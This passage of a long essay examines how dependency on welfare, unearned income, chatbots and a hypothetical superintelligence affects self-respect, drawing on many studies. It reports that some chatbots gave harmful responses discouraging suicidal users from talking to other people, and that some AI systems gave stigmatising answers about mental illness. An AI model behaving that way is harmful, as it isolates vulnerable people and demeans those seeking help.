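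*In praise of dependency*, a Humanitarian Practice Network article for aid workers, borrows the psychologist George Kelly's idea that everyone meets their needs through many "dispersed dependencies". A shopkeeper depends on customers, a bank, suppliers and her sister, while a refugee who is not legally allowed to work may depend on one agency for everything. On this view, the refugee's problem is that he has only one source of help, and he would be safer with several.

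### Self-respect on and off benefits

Most of this research records who claims, who works and for how long, and none of it measured self-respect. A mother who stays on a benefit for twelve years to look after a disabled son, and appeals when officials cut it, may have lost none of her self-respect. Official figures would count it as a success if another mother left after six months because a caseworker had convinced her that she was a parasite, and took a job where she never dared to ask for her overtime pay.

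Fraser and Gordon quote Clarence Thomas, later a Supreme Court judge, complaining in 1980 that his sister got angry when the postman was late with her welfare cheque. He took this as a sign of her dependence. But people also get angry when their wages are late. Her anger suggests she thought she was owed the money, which is closer to self-respect than quiet gratitude would have been.

Studies of happiness and distress after welfare-to-work reforms address the question a little more directly, but their results are mixed. Marcia Gibson, Hilary Thomson and colleagues conducted a Cochrane review of 12 randomised trials, with more than 27,000 participants, of programmes that pushed or helped lone parents into work. The programmes had very small effects on the parents' mental health. The reviewers suggested this might be because the programmes also had little effect on employment and income.

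Two national reforms seem to have had opposite effects on recipients' well-being. John Ifcher (2011), in *The Happiness of Single Mothers after Welfare Reform*, concluded that American single mothers became happier after the reforms of the 1990s. But the government had increased tax credits for low earners in the same years, so he could not attribute the gain to work requirements alone. In Britain, Sophie Wickham and colleagues (2020) studied Universal Credit, which combined six benefits into one and extended the conditions that claimants must meet. The share of unemployed people with signs of psychological distress rose by about 6.6 percentage points compared with people the change did not affect. One aim of the reform was to make work pay by withdrawing a single benefit at a single rate, but this financial incentive evidently did not protect claimants from the scheme's other effects.

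### Making it easier to leave

A provider that wants people to be free to leave a benefit should start with the withdrawal rate, added up across all the benefits a person receives. It should also tell claimants what they would keep. The woman in the example cannot respond to a generous rule she has never heard of, and an adviser could show her the four rows of the table in two minutes.

She should be able to try a job without losing her claim. If the provider kept the claim open for a year, she could take the 30-hour job knowing that payments would restart the week the job ended. This matters even more for disability benefits, where claimants have to prove that they cannot work. A man with multiple sclerosis who manages two mornings a week in a bookshop should not have to worry that officials will treat those mornings as proof that he was never ill.

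When people have lost skills, or employers think they have, training and paid trial placements address the problem directly, particularly if they start in the first few months. Claimants should be able to refuse placements that are useless to them. Children of long-term claimants need good schools and help finding a first job. The provider can offer these to every child in the district so that nobody is singled out as a claimant's child.

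A relief agency can tell people how long food aid will last, give them time to prepare before it stops, and press the government to let them work. Any provider that judges its scheme by how many people leave should also ask those who left, some months later, why they did and whether they would feel able to come back if they needed to.

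## Living on unearned income: lottery winners, heirs and people without paid work

People who live on benefits have usually had to show an official that they are poor, ill or out of work. Others, such as lottery winners, live on money they did not earn without having to show this. Their self-respect should also suffer if living on unearned money is damaging by itself, but not if the damage comes from having to claim need.

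### How winners feel years later

For a long time the best-known evidence was *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which the American psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 major winners with 22 other people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the 22 other people, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that ordinary pleasures look dull beside a big win and that people get used to what money buys.

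The paralysed group in the study rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale that ran up to 5, against 4.00 for the lottery winners and 3.82 for the comparison group. Many people wrongly remember the study as showing that winners and paralysed people are equally happy. It is also weak evidence that money doesn't increase happiness, because with only 22 people each in the winner and comparison groups, it would often have missed a difference between them smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations.

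Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, ran a much better test. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month but did not win a large prize. In another, people with a lucky scratch card drew a prize on television, and the researchers compared those who drew large sums with those who drew small ones. Only luck separated the people in each comparison. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so players had no reason to answer as they thought a winner should.

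| Outcome | Effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | +0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | +0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.016 | No |
| Mental health | +0.013 | No |

The effect on life satisfaction was small, about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it showed no sign of fading over the years. Most of it seems to have come from winners being happier with their finances.

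The mental health result is more relevant to self-respect. Lindqvist and colleagues used the GHQ-12, the questionnaire from the English trial of individual budgets, which includes questions about losing confidence and feeling worthless. It also asks about feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems, according to a summary from SOFI, the Stockholm University institute where Lindqvist works. If unearned money made people feel useless, winners should have scored worse on the negative questions. On those questions alone, they scored very slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not report the questions one by one, so less worry about bills could still hide a small loss of self-worth.

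### Whether winners and heirs go on working

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups of people who do not work or do not need to. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how people might fare if AI did much of today's paid work. In the American and Swedish studies they reviewed, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. Winners were more likely to do so if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or worked shorter hours.

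Chan and colleagues see this as evidence that work has value apart from the pay. That is probably true, but many of the prizes were too small to live on. The average prize in the Swedish study of work was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, which would give a 40-year-old less than $9,000 a year until she was 85, ignoring interest. The better evidence comes from an American study in which prizes averaged $7.2 million. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for most people to retire on. Those who stopped must have won a good deal more on average, so the wish to work may weaken as the money grows.

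Heirs are more like recipients of lifelong support, because many grow up expecting the money. In 1891 the industrialist Andrew Carnegie claimed that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth generally deadens the son's talents and energies. The economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in 1993 with American tax records. Single people who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000.

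That supports Carnegie's view of how heirs behave, but people who inherit a lot also differ in other ways from people who inherit little. They may have richer spouses, for example, or have worked less hard for years because they knew the money was coming. Jeffrey Brown, Courtney Coile and Scott Weisbenner partly addressed this problem in 2010 by separating expected from unexpected inheritances among older Americans. Inheriting made people more likely to retire, particularly when the inheritance was unexpected.

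Neither study shows that heirs think less of themselves. Tax records can show that a woman gave up her job at 55, but not whether she felt idle or was glad to have time for her garden. Unlike a benefit claimant, an heir also lives on money that belongs to her. If she quarrels with the trustees, a court will hear her case, and she does not have to show that she still needs the money.

### Retirement after unemployment

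Losing a job does far more harm than the loss of pay would explain. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study of workers whose plants closed. The workers' risk of dying was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Retired people also have no job, but over 90 per cent of retired Americans say they are satisfied with their lives. The two groups differ in age, savings and much else, so the contrast alone does not show why unemployment is so harmful.

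Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, avoided this problem by following people who went straight from unemployment to retirement. They used a German survey that interviews the same people every year, and found 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. Retirement gave these people no extra free time, and their days were much the same as before.

| Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) | Year before retiring | First year retired |
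|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The gain of 0.35 points is about what we would expect from a lottery prize of $490,000, based on the Swedish figures. This comparison between two countries is rough, but it gives an idea of how much a change of status can matter.

Hetschko and colleagues explained the gain with a theory of identity by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In this theory, people care about money and leisure, but also about how well they meet the expectations for their social category. An unemployed 59-year-old falls short because he is in the category "working age", whose members are expected to have jobs. When he joins the category "retired", nobody expects him to work, so he no longer falls short, although he has done nothing new. In regressions that adjusted for health, income and other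 circumstances, unemployed men gained more from retiring than otherwise similar men who retired from a job. The result was less clear for women, which fits the theory if the expectation to work is stronger for men.

Income also rose by about 6 per cent on average, although Chan and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged. A pension is more secure than an unemployment benefit, because officials cannot stop it when someone misses an appointment. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for income and job search, but not for this security. However, for much of the period, unemployed Germans aged 58 or over could choose to draw benefits without accepting job offers. Those who did were already under little official pressure, so escaping it cannot be the only reason they felt better.

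The study also left out anyone who still meant to return to work. Among those who had accepted retirement, satisfaction returned to roughly its level before their last spell of unemployment, according to the researchers' summary on the economics website VoxEU. They take this as a sign that losing one's identity as a worker is the main long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

Much of the harm to unemployed people may come from a standard that they and their neighbours apply to people of working age. The harm is probably a loss of appraisal self-respect. An unemployed man thinks he is failing to do what a decent person of his age does, though he may still know that he has the same rights as anyone else.

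### Choice and the norm to work

Chan and colleagues argue that choice is a main reason why retired people do better than unemployed people. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people say they were forced to retire, for example by illness, redundancy or the need to care for someone. Those forced out report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who wanted to be at home but had to work for the money.

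Some of the difference may arise because people who are miserable in retirement are more likely to remember being pushed. The German study also fits poorly with the argument about choice, since many of its unemployed people had to claim a pension as soon as they were eligible. A conference poster by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reports that the gain in satisfaction was even larger when an outside event caused the retirement. Being forced to retire hurts people who have a job and want to keep it, but it can be a relief to people who have looked for work without success and think they ought to find it.

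How much unemployment hurts also depends on how many other people are out of work. In Britain, the economist Andrew Clark found that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller where regional unemployment was higher. Hetschko and colleagues list similar results from Australia, Germany and South Africa. They also cite research by Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive, who measured each region's norm to work by how strongly its voters supported cuts to unemployment benefit. Unemployed people suffered less where that support was weaker.

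The usual explanation is that people feel less ashamed of breaking a rule that many others are breaking. Another possibility is that when a factory closes and half the town loses its jobs, everybody can see that the workers were not to blame. A bad year may also put more capable and cheerful people out of work, which would raise the average satisfaction of the unemployed even if nobody felt any better. The benefit of high unemployment is limited to satisfaction, since Chan and colleagues note that losing a job raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high. People who still have jobs may also be less happy, probably because they fear losing them.

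The same payment may therefore feel different depending on who else gets it. An unconditional income for the only jobless man in a village would do little to change what his neighbours expect of him. If a third of the village lived on it, that expectation might weaken, although these studies cannot show how quickly.

### Contented people with little power

Paid work also gives people bargaining power, which surveys of satisfaction can miss. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which having a job made women more likely to leave unhappy marriages but made no difference to women who were satisfied. A wife who lives happily on her husband's earnings therefore seems to have lost nothing, and would notice her weaker bargaining power only if the marriage went wrong.

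When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, partly because many of the women gave up years of earnings to bring up children. A woman who knows she could not afford to leave may stop objecting to things long before she thinks of divorce. Hill's deferential wife came to give her own wishes less weight without any such pressure, and financial dependence gives a woman a practical reason to do the same.

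Citizens of the Gulf states are a larger example. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. In Arab countries generally, public employees say they are happier than private ones. Many young people in the Gulf have waited for a government post rather than take a private job, so some of the region's high youth unemployment was voluntary.

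These citizens work for their pay, but the government decides how much there is and who gets it. When oil prices crashed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities. Some citizens protested, and the authorities often responded by restricting civic life further. A worker who dislikes her employer's terms can usually threaten to leave for another, but someone who depends on one government for work, fuel and electricity cannot. Other countries with high public employment do not treat protesters like this, so the cause may be the lack of elections rather than the jobs. What happened after the crash is still a good reason not to judge a scheme by how happy people are while the money lasts.

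Chan and colleagues conclude that people need choice, useful activities and security as well as money. Their evidence on activities is encouraging, as older people seem to benefit from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week. They also warn that a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, might make people dependent and take away their power to choose. This is less convincing because they base it on spouses and Gulf citizens, whose providers can attach conditions or withdraw support. They left out trials of basic income, partly because most participants do not fit their definition of people who neither work nor need to.

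### Basic income trials

Finland ran one of the best-known basic income trials in 2017 and 2018. Kela, the national social insurance agency, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and paid them €560 a month without conditions or a means test (Kela, *Basic income experiment*, 2020). The comparison group was everyone else who had received unemployment benefit from Kela in November 2016. Because €560 was about what the basic benefit paid after tax, the trial mainly tested the effect of changing the benefit's terms. Recipients no longer had to report to officials, and they kept the money if they found a job.

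*Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020) reports that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the comparison group. Big Issue's *Universal Basic Income boosted wellbeing and trust in Finland trial* adds that they were more confident that they could control their own future, which is the closest the trial came to measuring self-respect. These findings need caution because only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey. Recipients also knew they had been lucky, and those who felt grateful may have been keener to reply.

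The trial had little effect on work. Recipients worked about six days more on average than the comparison group, but that figure is uncertain because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people in 2018. In the first year, before the change, the two groups did not differ. Hämäläinen, one of the researchers, told The Nomad Today that for some people the obstacle to finding work was evidently neither bureaucracy nor financial incentives. Removing a benefit trap would not be enough to get them into work.

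In the United States, the non-profit OpenResearch tested a larger payment in a trial partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. In a 2024 paper on the trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that people who got $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They used most of the extra time for leisure. Their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly $1 less for every $8 they received. That is close to the result for Swedish lottery winners, who spent about 11 per cent of their winnings on working less.

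The recipients' mental health improved in the first year, when they were under less stress and had more reliable access to food, but Sarah Miller and colleagues found in a companion paper that these gains had faded by the second year. The Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, but their mental health did not clearly improve. Three years of payments is also too short to show what people do with an income they can rely on for life, because anyone who left a job would have needed another when the payments stopped.

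Almost none of the research on unearned income measures self-respect. The Swedish winners answered a few questions about self-worth in a longer questionnaire, the Finns answered one about control over their future, and the German respondents were asked only about satisfaction. Future trials should include Renger's statements about equal rights, along with questions about whether recipients could object if the payer changed the terms and what they would live on if the payments stopped. A satisfied recipient who answers "no" and "nothing" depends on the payer much as the happy wife without a job depends on her husband.

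## When the helper is a machine

Benefit claimants, care-home residents and refugees all depend on other people, even if they only deal with an official who sends the payments. Many people now take their problems to a chatbot. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 from a commercial online panel, and 35 per cent said they used AI tools at least once a week to deal with concerns about their mental health. A chatbot might suit people who find it humiliating to ask for help, but its help may also threaten how they see themselves.

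### Asking without an audience

Asking for help can make a person lose face because someone else learns that she cannot manage, may think less of her, and does her a favour that she ought to return. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how office workers weigh these drawbacks against the value of the help. A private question to a chatbot seems to avoid all of them. A trainee bookkeeper can ask a chatbot at midnight why her account won't balance without her colleagues knowing.

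At work, the effect of asking for help also depends on what kind of help an employee asks for. The University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021) reports that employees who asked colleagues to help them learn tended to feel more competent and to get better ratings from their supervisors. Colleagues and supervisors tended to think less of the abilities of people who asked for a ready-made solution. Chatbot users can ask for a ready-made solution without anyone thinking less of their abilities.

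*Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?* (Dolan, 2024) describes studies in which Jianna Jin and two colleagues tested whether embarrassment makes people prefer a machine. In one, 386 students chose between an online shop with a human agent and one with a chatbot. They preferred the chatbot for diarrhoea medicine and the human for hay fever medicine. In another, 595 people seeking advice about their skin were more willing to give their email address to a chatbot than to a human agent.

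Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* reports that Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang found a similar pattern with advisers. They asked 965 people to imagine having a large credit card debt. Most wanted a human adviser if unavoidable medical bills had caused the debt, but not if they had spent the money frivolously. In a later experiment, people described a real embarrassing problem of their own. They tried to justify their behaviour 33 per cent of the time when writing to a human, and 15 per cent of the time when writing to an AI. Benefit claimants who insist that they are not like other claimants may also be trying to justify themselves.

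The researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was, so these experiments are good evidence that embarrassment itself changes which helper people choose. Many of the problems were imaginary, though, and choosing a chatbot doesn't show that people thought better of themselves afterwards.

### Stigma and mental health support

Shame also keeps some people away from therapists. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, surveyed users of Ash, an emotional support chatbot. They analysed the answers of 395 people who had written about their experience of therapists or why they had never seen one. On a five-point scale, those who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful than those who did not.

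This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments. The people who mentioned shame may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. They did not use Ash more often, and the link with shame appeared only among people who had already tried therapy. Two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Ash.

Even if chatbots make it easier to talk, the stigma may remain. One interviewee quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) felt no shame with a chatbot but could not help feeling judged by a real person, even one who was not judging. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots mostly shield people from stigma without reducing it. It cites a study in which service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment. A soldier who tells the virtual interviewer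 about his nightmares might still hide them from his wife.

Some people also hide their use of a chatbot. In *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, patients with social anxiety valued an AI assistant partly because nobody could see them using it, and one had not told friends about it. Users may still encounter stigma from the AI itself. Chen and her colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems gave stigmatising answers about people with mental illness or drug problems.

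Shame is probably not the main reason most people use chatbots. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most participants gave constant availability as their top reason. Ueda and colleagues also found that people rated help from a human professional 1.7 points higher than help from AI on a seven-point scale, and that most would turn first to family or friends. Only the heaviest AI users rated professional and AI help about equally.

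### When a machine's help hurts

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found that a machine's help can be harder to accept than a colleague's. They asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions, the worker asked either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor for help. In others, ChatGPT or Taylor sent a message offering to help. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

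| Average threat (higher is worse) | Worker asked for help | Help came unasked |
|---|---|---|
| From a colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| From ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whichever the source, as one would expect from Schneider's experiment on assumptive help. Surprisingly, asking ChatGPT was more threatening than asking Taylor by 0.54 points, or about half a standard deviation (first column). If avoiding an audience were all that mattered, asking ChatGPT should have been less threatening.

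Harari and Amir attribute the difference between asking a colleague and asking ChatGPT to reciprocity. A worker who asks a colleague for help can check that colleague's slides next week, so the request is part of an exchange between equals. She can't return the favour to ChatGPT. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure whether participants thought about returning the favour. Asking ChatGPT might also have felt like cheating, or reminded people that their employer could replace them.

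In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined help from an AI built into their presentation software. Threat averaged 2.47 when they asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered help and waited for permission, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without asking. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The offer began "Hey, let me help you with this", which assumes that the worker needs help, so a more tactful offer might be less threatening.

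*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023), an experiment with 199 software developers, found that unrequested help from AI threatened them only if the AI was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 135 people, found that such help was more threatening when the task mattered to a person's identity.

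The result with the developers is hard to explain with social comparison theory, because a program is very unlike a developer. But the program does the same work, which may be enough for developers to compare themselves with it. In *The New Social Image*, AI that was less competent or took less initiative generally left people with a stronger sense that the work was theirs and meaningful.

### One's image and one's competence

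Embarrassed shoppers prefer machines, while office workers feel threatened by them, probably because shoppers are protecting their privacy and office workers their sense of competence. Someone buying diarrhoea medicine already knows that he has diarrhoea and just wants nobody else to know, so a chatbot suits him. A consultant who cannot finish her slides may not care who finds out, but she does care whether she is good at her job, and she will know that she needed ChatGPT even if nobody else does.

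The same person can want both to save face and to feel competent. Suppose a man who reads badly asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the council. He saves face because he doesn't have to show the letter to his neighbour. But if the chatbot then writes a fluent reply that he could never have written, he may feel more incompetent than before. He might have felt better if his neighbour had struggled through the letter with him.

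This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies of embarrassment mostly recorded which helper people chose, while Harari and Amir asked participants how competent they felt. An experiment could give people either an embarrassing problem or a failure at something they pride themselves on, provide help from either a person or a machine, and then measure their opinion of themselves.

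These studies also do not measure self-respect. A man might take his complaint about a damp flat to a chatbot because he thinks the housing office shouldn't have to bother with people like him. He may feel comfortable doing so, but he has stopped treating his claim as equal to other people's.

### Whether people feel they owe machines anything

In the 1990s the researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one experiment, he and B. J. Fogg found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) describes a study in which preschool children tried to reciprocate more often when playing with a robotic dog than with a stuffed one.

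But people can return a favour out of habit without feeling indebted. Chow and colleagues report research by Zhai and Qu in which workers felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from coworkers, felt more autonomous, and sought more help from AI as a result.

Greenberg's formula for indebtedness can explain only part of this. With the earlier scores for a lift to hospital, a driverless car that bears no costs would still create a debt of 12, compared with 13 for the neighbour who was going that way anyway. Gouldner's account seems to fit better because it also includes whether the helper was free to refuse. In experiments that Zulkey (2023) describes in *Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes*, participants thought rescue robots had less autonomy and courage than human rescuers.

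Owing a machine nothing makes it easier to ask for help, but according to Harari and Amir it also leaves the recipient with no way to reciprocate. Help from a machine could therefore relieve someone who hates being in debt but bother someone who needs to feel useful.

### What happens to asking other people

People who get help from a machine may ask each other for less feedback. Chow and colleagues had 248 American office workers, all regular users of AI, read ten short descriptions of work tasks, in some of which they had used AI. The workers then rated on a five-point scale how far they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Scores averaged 0.24 points lower when they had used AI, and for brainstorming the gap was 0.41 points. Scores did not differ significantly between tasks AI had assisted with and tasks it had done for them.

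Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more. Scores were 0.31 points lower when the worker had used AI privately than when they had used it in a shared workspace. The AI descriptions were split evenly between the two, so scores were roughly 0.4 points lower for private use than for working without AI, and about 0.1 lower for shared use. Some participants said that in a shared workspace, colleagues could see that they had already tried. Privacy makes it easy to ask a machine for help, but it may therefore make it harder to ask a person afterwards.

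Since every participant judged tasks with and without AI, this experiment can show that the descriptions changed what people said they would do, but not what they actually do at work. If people do ask colleagues for help less often, those colleagues also lose the benefits of helping. Using AI openly has another drawback, since *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were less inclined to help colleagues who worked with AI, partly because they thought those colleagues were lazy or avoiding responsibility.

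Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62 per cent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71 per cent were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so many were keeping their distress from people who might have helped.

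This is self-perceived burden, and people may exaggerate it here as cancer patients seemed to. Someone who confides only in a chatbot never finds out that her sister would have been glad to hear from her. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a theory that believing others would be better off without you contributes to suicidal desire. Using a chatbot to spare other people may therefore be less kind than it seems if it leaves that belief unchanged.

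Most participants found the chatbots helpful. Those with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, but they also reported relying more on chatbots and getting harmful responses more often, such as ones that discouraged them from talking to other people. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused any of this, because people who were more unwell may have had different conversations or remembered them differently.

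The same caution applies to the survey by Ueda and colleagues. Among AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28 per cent said they had gone less often since starting to use AI, and 14 per cent said they had gone more often. But among those currently seeing a professional, more reported an increase than a decrease. Some of those no longer seeing one may have finished treatment.

### Choosing how the machine helps

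Waiting until somebody asks is the safer default for tasks that people take pride in. But a machine that always waits will miss people who never ask, and adding a button to accept or decline each interruption did not help in Harari and Amir's experiment. They suggest letting people decide beforehand how much initiative the machine should take on each kind of task. A woman could tell her software to correct her invoices automatically but leave her short stories alone until she asks. This has not yet been tested, but she would at least have chosen the help she gets.

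Hints and solutions involve a similar trade-off. Bui (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about gratitude with an AI that either asked questions when they paused or suggested text. People found the suggested text easier to use, but those who accepted more of it felt less in control of their writing. People who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own, although some overlooked the questions. The link with control is only a correlation, because the writers decided how many suggestions to accept. Still, it makes sense to offer questions for a letter to a friend and a finished draft for a letter to the gas company, and to let people switch.

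Providers should also tell people when they are talking to a machine. When Jin and her colleagues did not tell 403 shoppers whether an online agent was human, those who worried most about how they came across were more likely to assume it was human. In another study, making a chatbot more human-like reduced people's preference for it over a human agent. So a plain chatbot with no name or photograph may suit embarrassing questions better than a friendly character does. Providers should also tell claimants who can read the conversation, because a promise of privacy doesn't help a claimant if her caseworker sees everything she writes.

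People who are struggling also need contact with other people. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, whereas suggestions of professional help had no detectable link with contacting anyone. This is also a correlation, but the suggestion is easy to make. A benefits office could likewise let people put questions to a chatbot that they are ashamed to ask a person, and give them the name of an official who can change the decision on their claim.

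## What the evidence predicts if a superintelligence provided everything

Chatbots can explain a letter or respond to a worry, but people still depend mostly on other people for food, housing and nursing. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, might change that. Suppose one exists, is benevolent, and permanently supplies everything everyone needs. Nobody has to apply or pay, and nobody can do anything for the system that it could not do better itself. These are large assumptions, particularly benevolence, but they let us ask how living on its help would affect people's self-respect.

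### Three views of such a world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that this goes well beyond the end of paid work. Tiny machines could exercise people's bodies during sleep, and AI could edit knowledge into their brains without study. Bostrom is mostly hopeful about such lives. He thinks they could still be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them demanding challenges.

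The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about "enfeeblement", in which people leave so much to machines that they lose the knowledge to run their own civilisation. He compares them to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that the greater loss would be people's capacity to care about anything, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice. He supports this with philosophical argument, not experiments.

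Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the arrangement even if it goes well. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree as long as someone has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if nobody uses that power. On this view, people under a kind superintelligence would still be unfree, like well-treated pets. A critic could reply that the argument is too broad, because it would also make believers unfree under a benevolent God. Sparrow's complaint is also about people's situation rather than how they see themselves, and a slave may know that he is his owner's equal. The danger to self-respect is that people who live this way for generations may stop believing they are equals.

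### Six features and the nearest findings

No study of help has involved anything like this provider, but each feature of the case resembles something researchers have studied.

| Feature of the provider | Nearest finding | What it predicts | How the case differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlike us | Help from a dissimilar person raised recipients' self-esteem (Fisher and Nadler, 1974) | Less threat | The dissimilar helper was still a person |
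| It has vast resources | Help from someone with plenty lowered recipients' opinion of themselves (Fisher and Nadler, 1976) | More threat | The groups were small, and the donor was a person who had more, not one who had everything |
| Its lead looks permanent | Help from a higher-status group upset people less when the gap looked fixed (Nadler and Halabi) | Less distress, perhaps from resignation | Both groups were human, and refusing help cost very little |
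| It needs nothing back | Students liked a donor less when he wanted no return than when he wanted an equal one (Gergen and colleagues) | More discomfort | The gift was some gambling chips from another player |
| It serves everyone | Americans attached less stigma to Social Security than to means-tested programmes (Lasky-Fink and colleagues) | Less stigma | People outside each programme helped to pay for it |
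| Nobody can leave it | Dependent wives and Gulf citizens had little bargaining power (Chan and colleagues) | Less agency | A wife can divorce and a citizen can emigrate, though it may cost them a great deal |

Fisher and Nadler's two experiments lead to opposite predictions here, because the provider would be both unlike us and immensely rich. Wealth may also matter because it makes a gift less of a sacrifice. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that keeping humans happy would take almost none of a sufficiently advanced system's resources. If so, recipients could not take the help as a sign that the provider had given something up for them, and would have to look for other signs of care, such as how well the help suited them.

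The same paper describes a possible "Garden of Eden" for hopefully all humans, or at least all the "good" ones. If it admitted only "good" people, the prediction of less stigma would no longer hold, because anyone turned away would have failed a test that everyone else had passed. Those admitted would also have reason to fear failing a later test.

The prediction that a provider unlike the recipient will be less threatening is also shaky. Software developers felt threatened by unrequested help from AI that was more competent than they were, and a superintelligence would always be more competent. In *Mentally preparing for the age of superintelligence*, the software developer Cory Zue writes that he has always thought of himself as smart and doesn't know where his self-worth will come from once any phone is smarter. He then reflects that his children don't care how smart he is, so he may lose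 some self-esteem but would keep what they value in him.

The six predictions concern different outcomes, so we cannot add them up. Someone who feels no stigma, for example, may still have no way to object to a decision. The prediction about agency needs the least extrapolation because it depends less on psychology than the others do. If one provider supplies all the food, anyone who falls out with it has nowhere else to get any. Stigma is also fairly likely to fall, as it does with universal benefits. How people would feel about the gap is much harder to predict, because nobody has studied recipients who believed that humanity had fallen behind for ever.

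### Why good mood would not settle the matter

If a superintelligence provided everything, asking people how they felt might not settle how it affected their self-respect, because different questions can give different answers about the same people. Chan and colleagues report research in which unemployed people felt about as good day to day as people with jobs, probably because they had more time for leisure, but were significantly less satisfied with their lives. Neither finding shows whether they thought their claims counted as much as anyone's.

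A superintelligence would make such answers even less useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains that the technology he describes could safely put people in perfect bliss and even make their lives feel full of meaning. If a provider can produce any feeling directly, recipients' good mood is no longer evidence that it treats them well.

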